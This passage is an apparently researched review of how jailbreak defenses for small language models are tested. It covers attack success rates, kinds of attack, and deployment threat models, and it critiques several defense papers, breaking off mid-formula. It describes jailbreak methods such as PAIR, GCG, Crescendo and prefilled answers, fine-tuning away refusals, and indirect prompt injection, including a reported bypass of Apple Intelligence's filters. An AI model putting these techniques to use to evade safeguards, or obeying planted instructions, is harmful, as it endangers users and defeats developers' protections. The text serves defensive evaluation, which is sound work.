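# Testing jailbreak defenses for small language models: static, transferred and adaptive attacks

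## What it means to say that a small model resists jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model give harmful output that its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers have proposed many defenses, and they usually support each one with a single figure, the share of attacks that still succeed with the defense in place. That figure is easy to misread, because a defense can stop every prompt in an old collection and still fail against someone who has read how it works. Saying that a model "resists jailbreaks" therefore means little unless we know what the attacker can see and how long they may keep trying.

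### Small models and where their defenses sit

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A small model has at most about 8 billion parameters, though authors draw the line in different places. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers a single user fast enough to be practical, which in 2025 meant most models under 10 billion parameters. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) sets the limit at 5 billion. The phone benchmark in Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems* instead counts a model as small if it fits in 8 GB of memory after quantization, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits. A model can now be small by memory but not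 by parameter count. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (July 2026) described a model of 27 billion parameters compressed to 3.9 GB, small enough for an iPhone 17 Pro.

More typical examples, both listed in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), are Apple's on-device model, with about 3 billion parameters, and the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.2. Such models are cheap and run on phones, laptops and single servers, and the user's data can stay on the device. But running a model locally also means that no company monitors the traffic for abuse and that there is little spare memory for safety filters.

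After its initial training on a huge body of text, a model will continue a harmful request about as readily as a harmless one. Developers then give it safety training, using examples of refusals or pairs of answers in which the safer one ranks higher, until refusal becomes the likely response to a harmful request. In many small models, this process is incomplete. Wang and colleagues put 70 harmful questions to 59 small models, and 37.3% of the models failed on more than half of the questions when asked plainly, with no jailbreak added. Jailbreak attacks had an average success rate above 40% on 61.0% of the models. Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi-3 models did better, and details of training explained the differences between models better than size did.

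A defense is anything added to stop jailbreaks. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts defenses by where they act. An input filter screens the prompt before the model processes it. A safety prompt adds standing instructions to the user's prompt. Extra training changes the model's parameters. During generation, a detector can monitor the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes to produce each token) and interrupt the response. An output filter checks the finished answer. The filters are often guard models, which are classifiers that may themselves be small language models.

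### What the attack success rate counts

Benchmarks supply a list of behaviors, which are harmful requests that an attack tries to get the model to answer. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) collects 100 of them and defines the attacker's task as a search for any prompt P that makes the model's output satisfy the harmful goal G. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether the output does so. The judge compares the output with the original request, because the jailbreak prompt may look nothing like that request. Judges make mistakes, and some are large enough to change a conclusion.

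The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases that the judge scores as harmful, where a case can be either a prompt or a behavior. ASR per prompt is the share of attack prompts that succeed. ASR per behavior is the share of tested behaviors for which at least one attack prompt succeeds. The two can differ widely. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one family of black-box attacks against Llama-3.1-8B in 36 settings, using the same 100 behaviors each time. About 97 of the 3,600 attack prompts succeeded, so the ASR per prompt was 2.7%. Those successes were spread over 43 different behaviors, so the ASR per behavior was 43%.

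Most published figures are of the second kind. For this reason, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the term "attack success rate" (ASR) misleading, since it suggests a share of attacks rather than a share of goals. They also found that papers often leave the definition ambiguous. Readers also need the undefended baseline, which is the ASR of the same attack on the same model without the defense. If that baseline is 3%, an ASR of 2% with the defense is little improvement.

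### The average and the worst case

Suppose a tester has n behaviors and one fixed attack a, and write s(a, b) = 1 if the attack gets behavior b answered and 0 if it does not. The usual figure is an average:

ASR(a) = (1/n) × the sum over all b of s(a, b)

An attacker is under no obligation to use a. Let A be the set of all attacks that someone with a given kind of access and a given budget could mount. The attacker needs only one of them to work on each behavior, so the quantity that matters for security is

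worst-case ASR = (1/n) × the sum over all b of the maximum of s(a, b) over every a in A

If a belongs to A, then s(a, b) can never exceed the maximum, for any behavior, and so ASR(a) can never exceed the worst case. The same goes for a set of a thousand fixed prompts, provided that sending them all lies within the attacker's budget. The measured figure is a lower bound. It may sit right at the worst case or far below it, and nothing in the figure itself tells the reader which. (The argument assumes the same defended system, the same behaviors and a judge that makes no errors. A judge that counts harmless answers as successes can push a measured ASR above the true one.)

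For Llama-3.1-8B, the lower bound rose from 17% with the best single setting of the attack to 43% with the best setting for each behavior. The 43% figure is still only a lower bound, because the 36 settings all come from one attack family and cover a small part of A.

Sampling more prompts works for estimating a model's average performance, but not its worst case. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples usually suffice for the average, and that no such shortcut exists for the worst case. If a system fails once in a billion times, as in their example, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching even one failure, while an adversary who looks for the failure may find it quickly. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and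 colleagues (2018) call the gap between the true risk and the risk measured with a particular attacker "obscurity". A defense with high obscurity still has its weaknesses, but they are hard for that attacker to find.

One successful attack is enough to refute the claim that a model resists jailbreaks, but a failed attack supports the claim only to the extent that there was reason to expect it to succeed.

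### Five kinds of attack

Testers who want to know whether a small model's jailbreak defense works draw their attacks from very different sources.

- A direct request is the harmful request with no jailbreak added. The tester tries the handle.
- A static attack is a jailbreak prompt from a fixed collection, unchanged whatever the defense does. The tester works through a ring of old keys that other people cut for other doors.
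- A transferred attack is a prompt that someone optimized against another model, or against this model before it had the defense, and then reused on the defended one. The tester files a key until it turns a similar lock, then carries it over to this door.
- A generic optimized attack is a standard search method run against the defended model but not altered to suit its defense. The tester stands at the right door with an ordinary set of picks and follows the manual, which was printed before this lock existed.
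- An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs with knowledge of the defense and optimizes against the defended system. A locksmith studies the drawings of the lock, makes a tool for it and reshapes the tool after each failure.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) add in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attack counts as adaptive only if the attacker builds it after the defense is completely specified. If the defenders then change the defense, the attacker gets the new specification.

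Jailbreak attacks differ in how much access the attacker has to the model and how large the attack budget is. With white-box access, the attacker can inspect the model's weights and internal states. With black-box access, the attacker can only send prompts and see the outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an intermediate case, in which the attacker also sees the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. The attack budget is the number of queries, optimization steps or hours of work that the attacker may use per behavior.

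The list is not a strict ranking, because a poorly designed adaptive attack can do worse than a good static collection. Athalye and colleagues therefore advise running many attacks and scoring each test case by the attack that did best on it. This is the maximum in the formula above, taken over only the attacks available.

### Trying again

Budget matters even to an attacker with no skill at all. If one try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then k tries all fail with probability (1−p)^k. The chance of at least one success is

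1 − (1−p)^k

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that succeeds on 1% of tries (p = 0.01). If the same attack is tried 90 times, the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 60%.

They also sent 50 direct requests to Llama 2-7B once each, and none succeeded. They then sent each request 100 times, unchanged, using the default randomness setting of Ollama, a program for running models locally. This time, 25 of the 50 requests produced at least one answer that the judge model scored as harmful. An informal reading by hand put the share nearer 42%. Nobody had validated the judge for this use, so the exact share is uncertain, but the hand count is close enough that judge error alone probably doesn't explain the rise from zero.

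The formula gives the direction of the effect but is a poor guide to its size, because real tries on the same behavior share that behavior's difficulty and so are not independent. If 100 behaviors each have p = 1%, 90 tries apiece will break about 60 of them. If one behavior always gets an answer and the other 99 never do, the average p is still 1%, but 90 tries apiece will break exactly one. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of such differences between requests when they sampled two Llama 2 chat models 49 times per request at various levels of randomness. The average success rate of a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest levels, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries climbed as randomness rose, because more requests moved from practically no chance of success to a slight one.

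An attacker who learns from refusals also breaks the assumption, because later tries are better than earlier ones and the formula gives too low a figure. Some testers, including Wang and colleagues, switch off random sampling to make their results reproducible. The same prompt then returns the same answer every time, so trying it a hundred times is no more likely to succeed than trying it once.

### What image classifiers taught

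Researchers knew that defenses needed adaptive tests before anyone jailbroke a chatbot. From about 2013, they studied adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make an image classifier mislabel them. Defenses were proposed and broken quickly. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that attackers could evade ten proposed detectors of such images by taking the detectors into account. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) places this result at the start of a long cycle of defenses and breaks. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient, the signal that attackers use to decide how to change each pixel. These defenses did not eliminate adversarial images, and once the researchers found substitutes for the gradient,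 they defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

Uesato and colleagues provide perhaps the clearest example. The winning entry in a 2017 defense competition used one neural network to clean each image before passing it to a classifier. Its designers had tested it with a transferred attack, using images optimized against the classifier alone, and in a replication it kept 75% accuracy under that test. When Uesato and colleagues optimized images against both networks together, accuracy fell to 0%.

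*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses tested adaptively by their own designers rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet the same researchers got past all thirteen of the recent defenses they tried, almost all of which had been tested adaptively. A common fault was to call a test adaptive when it reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense, without changing it for the new one.

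Adaptive testing did not break every defense, which is one reason to trust it. Adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attack images generated during training, kept a modest accuracy of about 47% on a standard set of small images in the tests of both 2018 papers.

Language model researchers mostly did not adopt this habit. Nasr and colleagues find that jailbreak defenses are typically tested against fixed prompt sets or generic searches with small budgets, and they consider the state of testing worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier. When they attacked twelve published defenses again, most failed.

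## Deciding which attacker a small model has to withstand

Whether a defense works depends on the attacker. The same small model can run on a laptop whose owner wants harmful answers from it, on a company's server, or inside an email app that summarizes incoming messages. Attackers in these three settings see and control different things, so a decisive test for one attacker may be irrelevant to another.

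### A user with the model on their own device

Many small models are open-weight, so anyone can download their weights. A user with the weights can read the activations, rewrite the safety prompt, delete any filter that runs alongside the model, and write the opening words of the model's answer so that it begins by complying. The user can also fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) until it no longer refuses. Controls on inputs and outputs cannot constrain someone with direct access to the weights (*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, 2025).

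Researchers have tried to build models that resist hostile fine-tuning, so far with limited success. The second update of *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo these defenses. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites a case in which ten unrelated examples were enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods for erasing dangerous knowledge withstand at most several hundred training steps. It also reports that removing text on biological hazards before the initial training made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning the material than methods applied afterwards did.

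The relevant test for this attacker is therefore a fine-tuning attack with a stated number of examples and steps. We can learn very little here from a jailbreak attack success rate.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. A safety prompt or filter may help somewhat against someone who pastes in a jailbreak from a forum. But that person can also download one of the many models that others have already fine-tuned to stop refusing.

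### A user of a hosted model

When a company runs the model on its own server, the attacker sends prompts and sees answers. The company can log the traffic, limit the number of queries and close accounts. The appropriate test is therefore a black-box adaptive attack with a realistic query budget.

However, if the company built its product on a public model, the attacker can practice on the original in private. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much such practice might help. They took 75 base models of 1 billion parameters, each from a separate initial training run, and gave each one the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. They then sent 3,212 jailbreak prompts to all 150 models, 20 times each. Two models with the same base failed on nearly the same prompts. Their failure rates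 across the prompts had a correlation of 0.984, compared with 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data. The best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs with the same base, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs.

The siblings had the same safety data, and a company that adds its own safety data would presumably move its model further from the public one. The result is still a good reason to test a hosted model with transferred attacks. The tester would optimize prompts with full access to the public base model, then refine them against the hosted system.

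Some companies also let customers fine-tune hosted models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights were never public. A company that sells fine-tuning therefore needs to test its defenses against attackers who use it.

### A third party whose text the model reads

In the third deployment, the user is the victim. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document and waits for an assistant to process it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* explains that it works because the outside text reaches the model in the same stream as the user's instructions. The attacker needs no access to the conversation, only the ability to place content where the model will read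 it, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

This attacker cannot change the weights, the safety prompt or the filters, often never sees the output, and may get only one try per victim.

The attacker also usually has a different aim, such as a false summary or an unwanted action, which the model may not have learned to refuse. A benchmark of harmful requests therefore covers only part of the threat. To test the rest, an evaluator can place the attacker's text inside a document, give the model an ordinary task and check whether the model follows the planted instructions.

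Some web pages already contain instructions planted for language models. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) confirmed about 15,300 of them, most from a search of 1.2 billion web addresses. Around 70% were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. Nobody had tuned these instructions against the models, so the figures are for static attacks.

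Deliberate attacks can succeed far more often. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* describes how security researchers combined two techniques against the on-device model in Apple Intelligence and got the result they wanted in 76 of 100 trials. They did not know exactly how Apple's filters worked, according to 9to5Mac's *Researchers detail how a prompt injection attack bypassed Apple Intelligence protections*. The researchers told Apple in October 2025, and Fox News reports that Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, so the 76% applies to older versions.

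An attacker doesn't need to know which model will read the text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that beat weak models seldom worked on stronger ones.

### White-box testing and the retraining objection

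One argument for making white-box tests the standard for small models is that a defense cannot rely on hiding the weights if anyone can download them. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the set A of possible attacks is larger and the worst-case ASR is at least as high. White-box testing also takes much less compute on a small model than on a large one.

The objection to white-box testing of prompt defenses is that someone who holds the weights doesn't need a clever prompt, because they can retrain the model or delete the safety prompt. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, makes this point about supplying the first words of an answer, which he treats as a useful probe but not as a realistic attack on local weights. By the same reasoning, a white-box test of a prompt filter for phones, such as LiteLMGuard,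 measures the difficulty of an attack that a skilled device owner would never use.

The objection seems right for the device owner, but it fails in the other two deployments, where the person who studies the weights does not control the copy under attack. Someone who plants text in a web page can download the same model that runs on the victim's phone, use its gradients to find a prompt that works, and publish it. Retraining their own copy would not change the victim's. The same is true of a customer attacking a hosted model with a public base. In both cases a prompt-level defense matters, and the attacker may have prepared with full access to the model. Black-box testing is therefore a fair standard only where the weights are secret.

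A tester with white-box access can still choose attacks that don't use gradients. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the most effective attack overall was PAIR, a black-box method in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. PAIR succeeded more than 60% of the time on most models.

### How vulnerable small models are without a defense

Wang and colleagues provide the broadest set of undefended baselines. They ran 12 attacks on small models from 15 families, ranging from 135 million to 5 billion parameters, and found an average ASR above 40% on 61.0% of the models. Five of the attacks use gradients, two use the probabilities of possible next tokens, and five are black-box methods, including the direct request.

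Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, tested 13 models of up to about 4 billion parameters, with three models of 7 or 8 billion for comparison. Most of the 13 refused direct harmful requests fairly reliably, but this did not reliably predict how they handled jailbreaks. Qwen2.5-3B answered only 0.8% of direct requests but had the highest average attack success rate of all, 50.4%, across five jailbreak methods. TinyLlama-1.1B answered 63.8% of direct requests, but its average under jailbreaks was lower, at 35.2%.

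A low ASR on a very weak model may only mean that the model did not understand the attack, so TinyLlama's lower figure is not a sign of safety. Yi and colleagues read its answers and found that it often produced meaningless phrases because it could not follow the more complicated prompts. Wang and colleagues saw the same thing in MobiLlama-0.5B. It answered 52.9% of direct requests, but Crescendo, a method that works toward the harmful request over several turns of conversation, succeeded in only 1.4% of attempts.

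After training a model on example answers, some developers add a second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. In most of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, models trained with DPO were easier to attack. For MiniCPM-2B, the attack success rate on direct requests was 18.6% without DPO and 45.7% with it. A plausible reason is that the pairs rewarded helpfulness and contained too few refusals.

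Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can have a similar effect. Yi and colleagues measured an ASR of 47.4% on direct requests for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, compared with 5.9% for Llama3-8B. The cause seems to be the training data rather than distillation itself. Wang and colleagues tested two distilled 1.5-billion-parameter models whose training data included reasoning about safety, and their average ASRs across the 12 attacks were 6.7% and 1.6%. Yi and colleagues also suspect that compressing a model's architecture, such as by sharing parameters between layers, weakens safety, but they had no controlled comparison to show it.

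### Does size matter?

Researchers disagree about how a model's size affects its vulnerability to jailbreaks. Among the models Wang and colleagues tested, size had almost no relation to average attack success rate (a rank correlation of +0.11, on a scale from −1 to +1). For two attacks that used long, elaborate prompts, the correlations were +0.44 and +0.50, so larger models tended to do worse, probably because they understood the prompts better.

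Yi and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that safety improves with size. The average jailbreak success rate is 31% for the 13 smaller models and 25% for the three larger ones. Within Qwen2.5, however, the rate rises with size, from 34.3% at 0.5 billion parameters to 41.9% at 1.5 billion and 50.4% at 3 billion.

The strongest evidence that small models are weaker against jailbreaks comes from *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), in which Pal put 400 harmful requests inside published jailbreak templates and sent them to 12 models. For Qwen2.5, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 70.8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. The comparison does not isolate size, since the small models ran locally in 4-bit form and the large ones on hosted services with different sampling settings. Many of the smallest models' replies were also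 incoherent. But when Pal subtracted the whole share of incoherent replies from each ASR, most of the small models still averaged about 40%, against 16% for the large ones. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini was the exception among the small models, at 25.4% before that correction.

Some of these numbers are hard to reconcile. Wang and colleagues also used fixed, human-written templates, but their ASR for Qwen2.5-0.5B was 14.9%, far below 70.8%. The templates, judges and sampling settings all differed, and neither study shows how much each contributed to the gap.

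Other recent work is just as divided:

- *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between size and ASR, but with only seven models this could be chance (p = 0.12).
- *JailBound* (2026) found the highest ASR at intermediate sizes in three model series, at 14, 9 and 12 billion parameters.
- *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that larger models were more vulnerable to attacks that use gradients or token probabilities.

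Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the attacks. Fixed templates succeed more often against very small models than very large ones, while attacks that the model must understand to be affected by can become more effective as the model becomes more capable. The attacker's compute budget also matters. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) warns that experiments with a fixed attack budget support only limited conclusions about model size, because more compute could drastically change the attack success rate.

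Small models have one clear disadvantage, which is that anyone attacking them can easily find a more capable model to help. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target and found that attack success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker.

### Quantized copies

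The model on a phone is usually a quantized copy, often with each weight rounded to one of 16 values (4 bits). Testers commonly evaluate the original, and studies disagree about whether the results carry over to the copy. *MOMAT* (2026) describes quantized models as far more susceptible to jailbreaks, whereas Yi and colleagues found no obvious weakening in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Wang and colleagues found slightly lower attack success rates across the Qwen2.5 series. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier work on models quantized after training and calls the results inconclusive.

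Kaya's experiment helps explain why. He compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies. On jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B complied 45.0% of the time and its copy 34.8%, though the copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. Qwen2.5-3B's copy was more compliant than the original, but only when Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant answer. Harmful continuations then rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. The third model showed no significant change. When Kaya replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size, the shifts almost disappeared on average. The shifts depended on the particular pattern of rounding, and a different 4-bit format changed neither Llama's behavior nor Qwen's.

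*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) reports a larger change in a smaller model. Qwen3-1.7B complied with 56.7% of unsafe requests at full precision and 77.6% at 4 bits. But 42% of the 4-bit replies were so repetitive that the researchers classed them as incoherent, which makes the increase hard to interpret. Because results vary this much, the only safe course is to test the exact copy that users will run.

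### What the tested defenses achieved

Yi and colleagues tested two defenses on four small models against two attacks. Screening prompts with the guard model Llama-Guard-3-8B cut ASRs from between 20% and 80% to between 0% and 2%. SmoothLLM, which makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses to them, left ASRs between 0% and 20%. The guard model's result looks better than it is. The guard has 8 billion parameters, at least twice as many as any model it protected, which makes it a poor fit for a phone. It also judged whether attacks succeeded, so a harmful exchange of a kind it fails to recognize could pass the filter and go uncounted.

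Wang and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, which is more realistic for a device. It roughly halved the ASR of most attacks but lowered that of SimpleAdaptive, which combines a template with an optimized suffix, by only 2%. Their other three prompt-level defenses were just as uneven:

- A filter for improbable strings of text stopped nearly all attacks by GCG, which uses gradients to build such strings, but had almost no effect on PAIR's natural-sounding prompts.
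- Splitting the prompt into unusual tokens brought ASR down to about 20% for most attacks, partly by garbling the request. One model read "identity theft" as "identify the ft", and harmless requests can suffer the same damage.
- A safety reminder added to the prompt reduced ASR by at most 16%, and it did least for the models with the weakest safety training. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* reports a drop of 40 percentage points from a similar reminder, but on only two models and 20 prompts each.

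The training-based defense, R2D2, fine-tunes a model on jailbreak prompts that are updated during training. Wang and colleagues applied it to three of the more vulnerable models, with SimpleAdaptive as the training attack. Average ASR across all 12 attacks fell from 58% to 10%, and SimpleAdaptive stopped working. PAIR's average fell from 81% to 21%, while Crescendo's barely changed from 43%. The training covered single-prompt attacks, and it gave a hosted chatbot built on one of these models little protection from a user who spread the request over a conversation.

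## Sorting published tests by the kind of attack they ran

R2D2's training stopped SimpleAdaptive but barely affected Crescendo, so a success rate for a defense means little unless the reader knows which attacks produced it. Papers name their attacks but rarely say which of the five kinds each one is. Readers can't tell the kind from the name alone, because the same method can produce a transferred attack in one experiment and a generic optimized attack in another.

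### Four questions about a test

Readers can usually identify the kind of attack by asking four questions about each attack in a paper:

1. Did the prompts come from a public collection, from the researchers themselves or from an algorithm?
2. If an algorithm optimized the prompts, which model was its target?
3. Did the researchers generate the prompts again after adding the defense?
4. Did they change the attack to suit the defense?

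Where the paper gives no answer, the reader should write "not stated" and not guess what a careful researcher would have done.

A prompt that nobody optimized is a direct request or a static attack. A prompt optimized on a different system is a transferred attack. If the search ran on the defended system, the attack is a generic optimized attack, or an adaptive one if the researchers also redesigned the search around the defense. When a paper omits a detail needed to choose between two labels, its test supports only the weaker one.

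For a filter or a detector, the defended system includes the model and the added component. If a tester runs a standard search with the filter off and then sends the finished prompts through the filter, the attack is transferred. The search used the right model, but the filter didn't influence the search. The designers of the 2017 image-cleaning defense made the same mistake.

The third question matters only for attacks that learn from the target's responses. PAIR does, so a run against the defended model can find weaknesses that prompts saved from an earlier run would miss. PAP has a language model rephrase the request persuasively without using the target's responses, so generating its prompts again after adding the defense would not make them any better suited to it. In a table of 34 attack methods, Xu and colleagues mark 24, including PAIR, as needing feedback from the target model, and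 10, including PAP, as needing none.

### Tests on fixed prompts

In *EASE*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to reason about safety before answering, but only when a prompt looks like a jailbreak. In the first stage, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote reasoned refusals to 10,000 harmful requests, and the small model learned to imitate them. In the second, the researchers sent 10,000 jailbreak prompts to the original small model, selected 1,500 that had succeeded, and trained the model to give reasoned refusals to those. They mixed in ordinary requests with direct answers so that the model would not reason at length about every prompt.

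They tested three models on four fixed sets. StrongReject contains direct requests, WildJailbreak contains requests rewritten with jailbreak tactics, DAN contains jailbreak prompts from online platforms, and WildChat contains malicious requests from real conversations with ChatGPT. The table gives the ASR per prompt before and after training.

| Fixed set | Prompts | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.2-3B |
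|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 313 | 4.79% → 0.96% | 2.24% → 0.32% | 4.79% → 0.32% |
| WildJailbreak | 2,000 | 42.79% → 6.90% | 46.70% → 5.35% | 32.50% → 3.35% |
| DAN | 1,405 | 8.41% → 3.45% | 13.06% → 2.55% | 12.22% → 4.35% |
| WildChat | 370 | 32.16% → 11.89% | 29.19% → 12.16% | 40.27% → 8.38% |

The WildJailbreak result is the most impressive, but the 10,000 jailbreak prompts in the second stage came from that dataset's own training split. Shi and colleagues report that no test prompt appeared in the training data, but the two splits probably share many tactics. The ASR fell by a factor of 6 to 10 on WildJailbreak, but only about 2 to 5 on DAN and WildChat. We would expect this gap if the models had learned WildJailbreak's style in particular, although the sets also differ in other ways.

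WildChat is not fully independent of the training data either, because WildJailbreak's tactics come from real chat logs that included WildChat. DAN is therefore the best of the three jailbreak sets for judging how the defense handles unfamiliar prompts. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ASR for DAN fell from 8.41% to 3.45%.

A fixed set can also contain no jailbreaks. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) surrounds Qwen3-4B with a series of checks. The input check admits any request that matches a listed harmless pattern. It rejects any other request that matches a rule for harmful requests or that a guard model flags. Later stages choose how to handle the request, look up supporting documents and check the finished answer.

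The ASR on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, was 15.75% without these checks and 0.25% (one request) with them. Zhou and colleagues describe no jailbreak method for this test, so they apparently sent the requests unmodified. If so, the test measured only how well the checks stop direct requests. It also provides little evidence about the output check, since the ASR stayed at 0.25% without it. Removing the input check raised the ASR to 6.75%.

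They also wrote 107 prompts by hand to probe the system for weaknesses. It blocked 104 of them, or 97.2%.

| Group | Prompts | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Typographic variants (E1) | 24 | 24 |
| Other surface changes (E2) | 23 | 23 |
| Other surface changes (E3) | 9 | 6 |
| Jailbreak framings | 36 | 36 |
| Restatements in five languages | 15 | 15 |

All three misses were in E3, the smallest group. An attacker who chose that kind of prompt would have succeeded a third of the time, though with only nine prompts that rate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval about 12% to 65%). The overall figure of 97.2% also depends on how many prompts of each type the researchers wrote. If all five groups counted equally, it would be 93.3%.

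The hand-made set counts as a static test rather than an adaptive one. The designers knew their own system, but they do not report tailoring the prompts to its checks or revising prompts that failed. They call it a diagnostic test and say it does not guarantee coverage.

The system did worse on two other fixed sets. It failed to block 12% of 200 harmful prompts from a dataset published by Anthropic, and it mishandled 45 of 240 harmful or adversarial cases (19%) in the researchers' own test suite. These failure rates are not directly comparable with the 0.25% on HarmBench because the scoring rules differed. For example, the Anthropic test counted only blocks by the added checks, not refusals by Qwen itself. Even so, the HarmBench result alone makes the system look much better than all four results do together.

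### What a direct request can test

Direct requests are the right test for some threats. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who publishes a tampered model that becomes unsafe when quantized. In this scenario, a user downloads the model to a phone, notices that it refuses nothing and asks it harmful questions directly. The threat model explicitly excludes jailbreaks by that user.

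The defense is a classifier with 15 million parameters that runs on the phone and decides whether a prompt should reach the model. The researchers trained it on 2,440 prompts written by GPT-4o, half that the model should answer and half that it should refuse. They tested it with seven models of 1.9 to 3.8 billion parameters, on sets of 50 and 120 harmful requests. Without the classifier, three of the models gave unsafe answers to more than 80% of the direct requests. The classifier removed at least 87% of unsafe responses on average, across direct requests and two jailbreak methods.

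One of those methods, DeepInception, places the request inside nested fictional scenes, and the filter blocked every such prompt. Nakka and colleagues appear to have used it as a fixed template, which would make the attack static. The perfect score is hard to interpret because every prompt in the test was harmful, so a filter that had learned to block nested stories would do as well as one that recognized the harmful requests inside them. Putting harmless requests into the same template would show which the filter had learned to do.

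### Optimized prompts of uncertain origin

The second jailbreak method in the LiteLMGuard test was AutoDAN, which improves readable jailbreak prompts over many rounds by scoring them on a target model. Nakka and colleagues do not say which model they used as the target or whether they generated new prompts with the filter in place. The attack was transferred if they optimized the prompts on the language models alone, with no information about the filter, and a generic optimized attack if the search received the filter's refusals. Without these details, the paper supports only the weaker label, a transferred attack.

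The same doubt applies to the PAIR results for EASE. Besides the four fixed sets, Shi and colleagues ran PAIR, PAP and a set of human-written jailbreaks on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, another public benchmark. PAIR's success rate fell from 40% to 2% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 42% to 2% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 36% to 0% on Llama3.2-3B.

If the researchers ran PAIR again on each trained model, these results are fairly good evidence, because the attacking model would have revised its prompts in response to the new refusals and still mostly failed. If they reused prompts that PAIR had found on the original models, the results show only that some old prompts stopped working after training. The researchers do not say which they did. They describe the test data as AdvBench "augmented with PAIR attacks", which sounds like a stored set of prompts but could also describe fresh ones.

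The sample is small under either reading. A rate of 2% means one success in 50, so the true rate on similar requests could be as high as about 10%.

With TERM, one sentence in an appendix largely settles the matter. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, describe a defense that adjusts the model's activations while it writes. The defense monitors attention, which is the way a model spreads weight over earlier tokens as it processes the current one. If there are K earlier tokens and token i receives a share pᵢ of the weight, the normalized entropy of attention is

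H = −(1/log K) × the sum over all i of pᵢ log pᵢ

H is 0 when all the weight is on one token and 1 when it is spread evenly. TERM measures H at the end of the prompt, then watches for a rise above that level as the model generates its answer. It converts the changes into a running signal C between 0 and 1, in which recent tokens count most. Then it takes the update that one chosen layer makes to the activations of the latest tokens and multiplies it by

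ω = the larger of 1 − βC and −1

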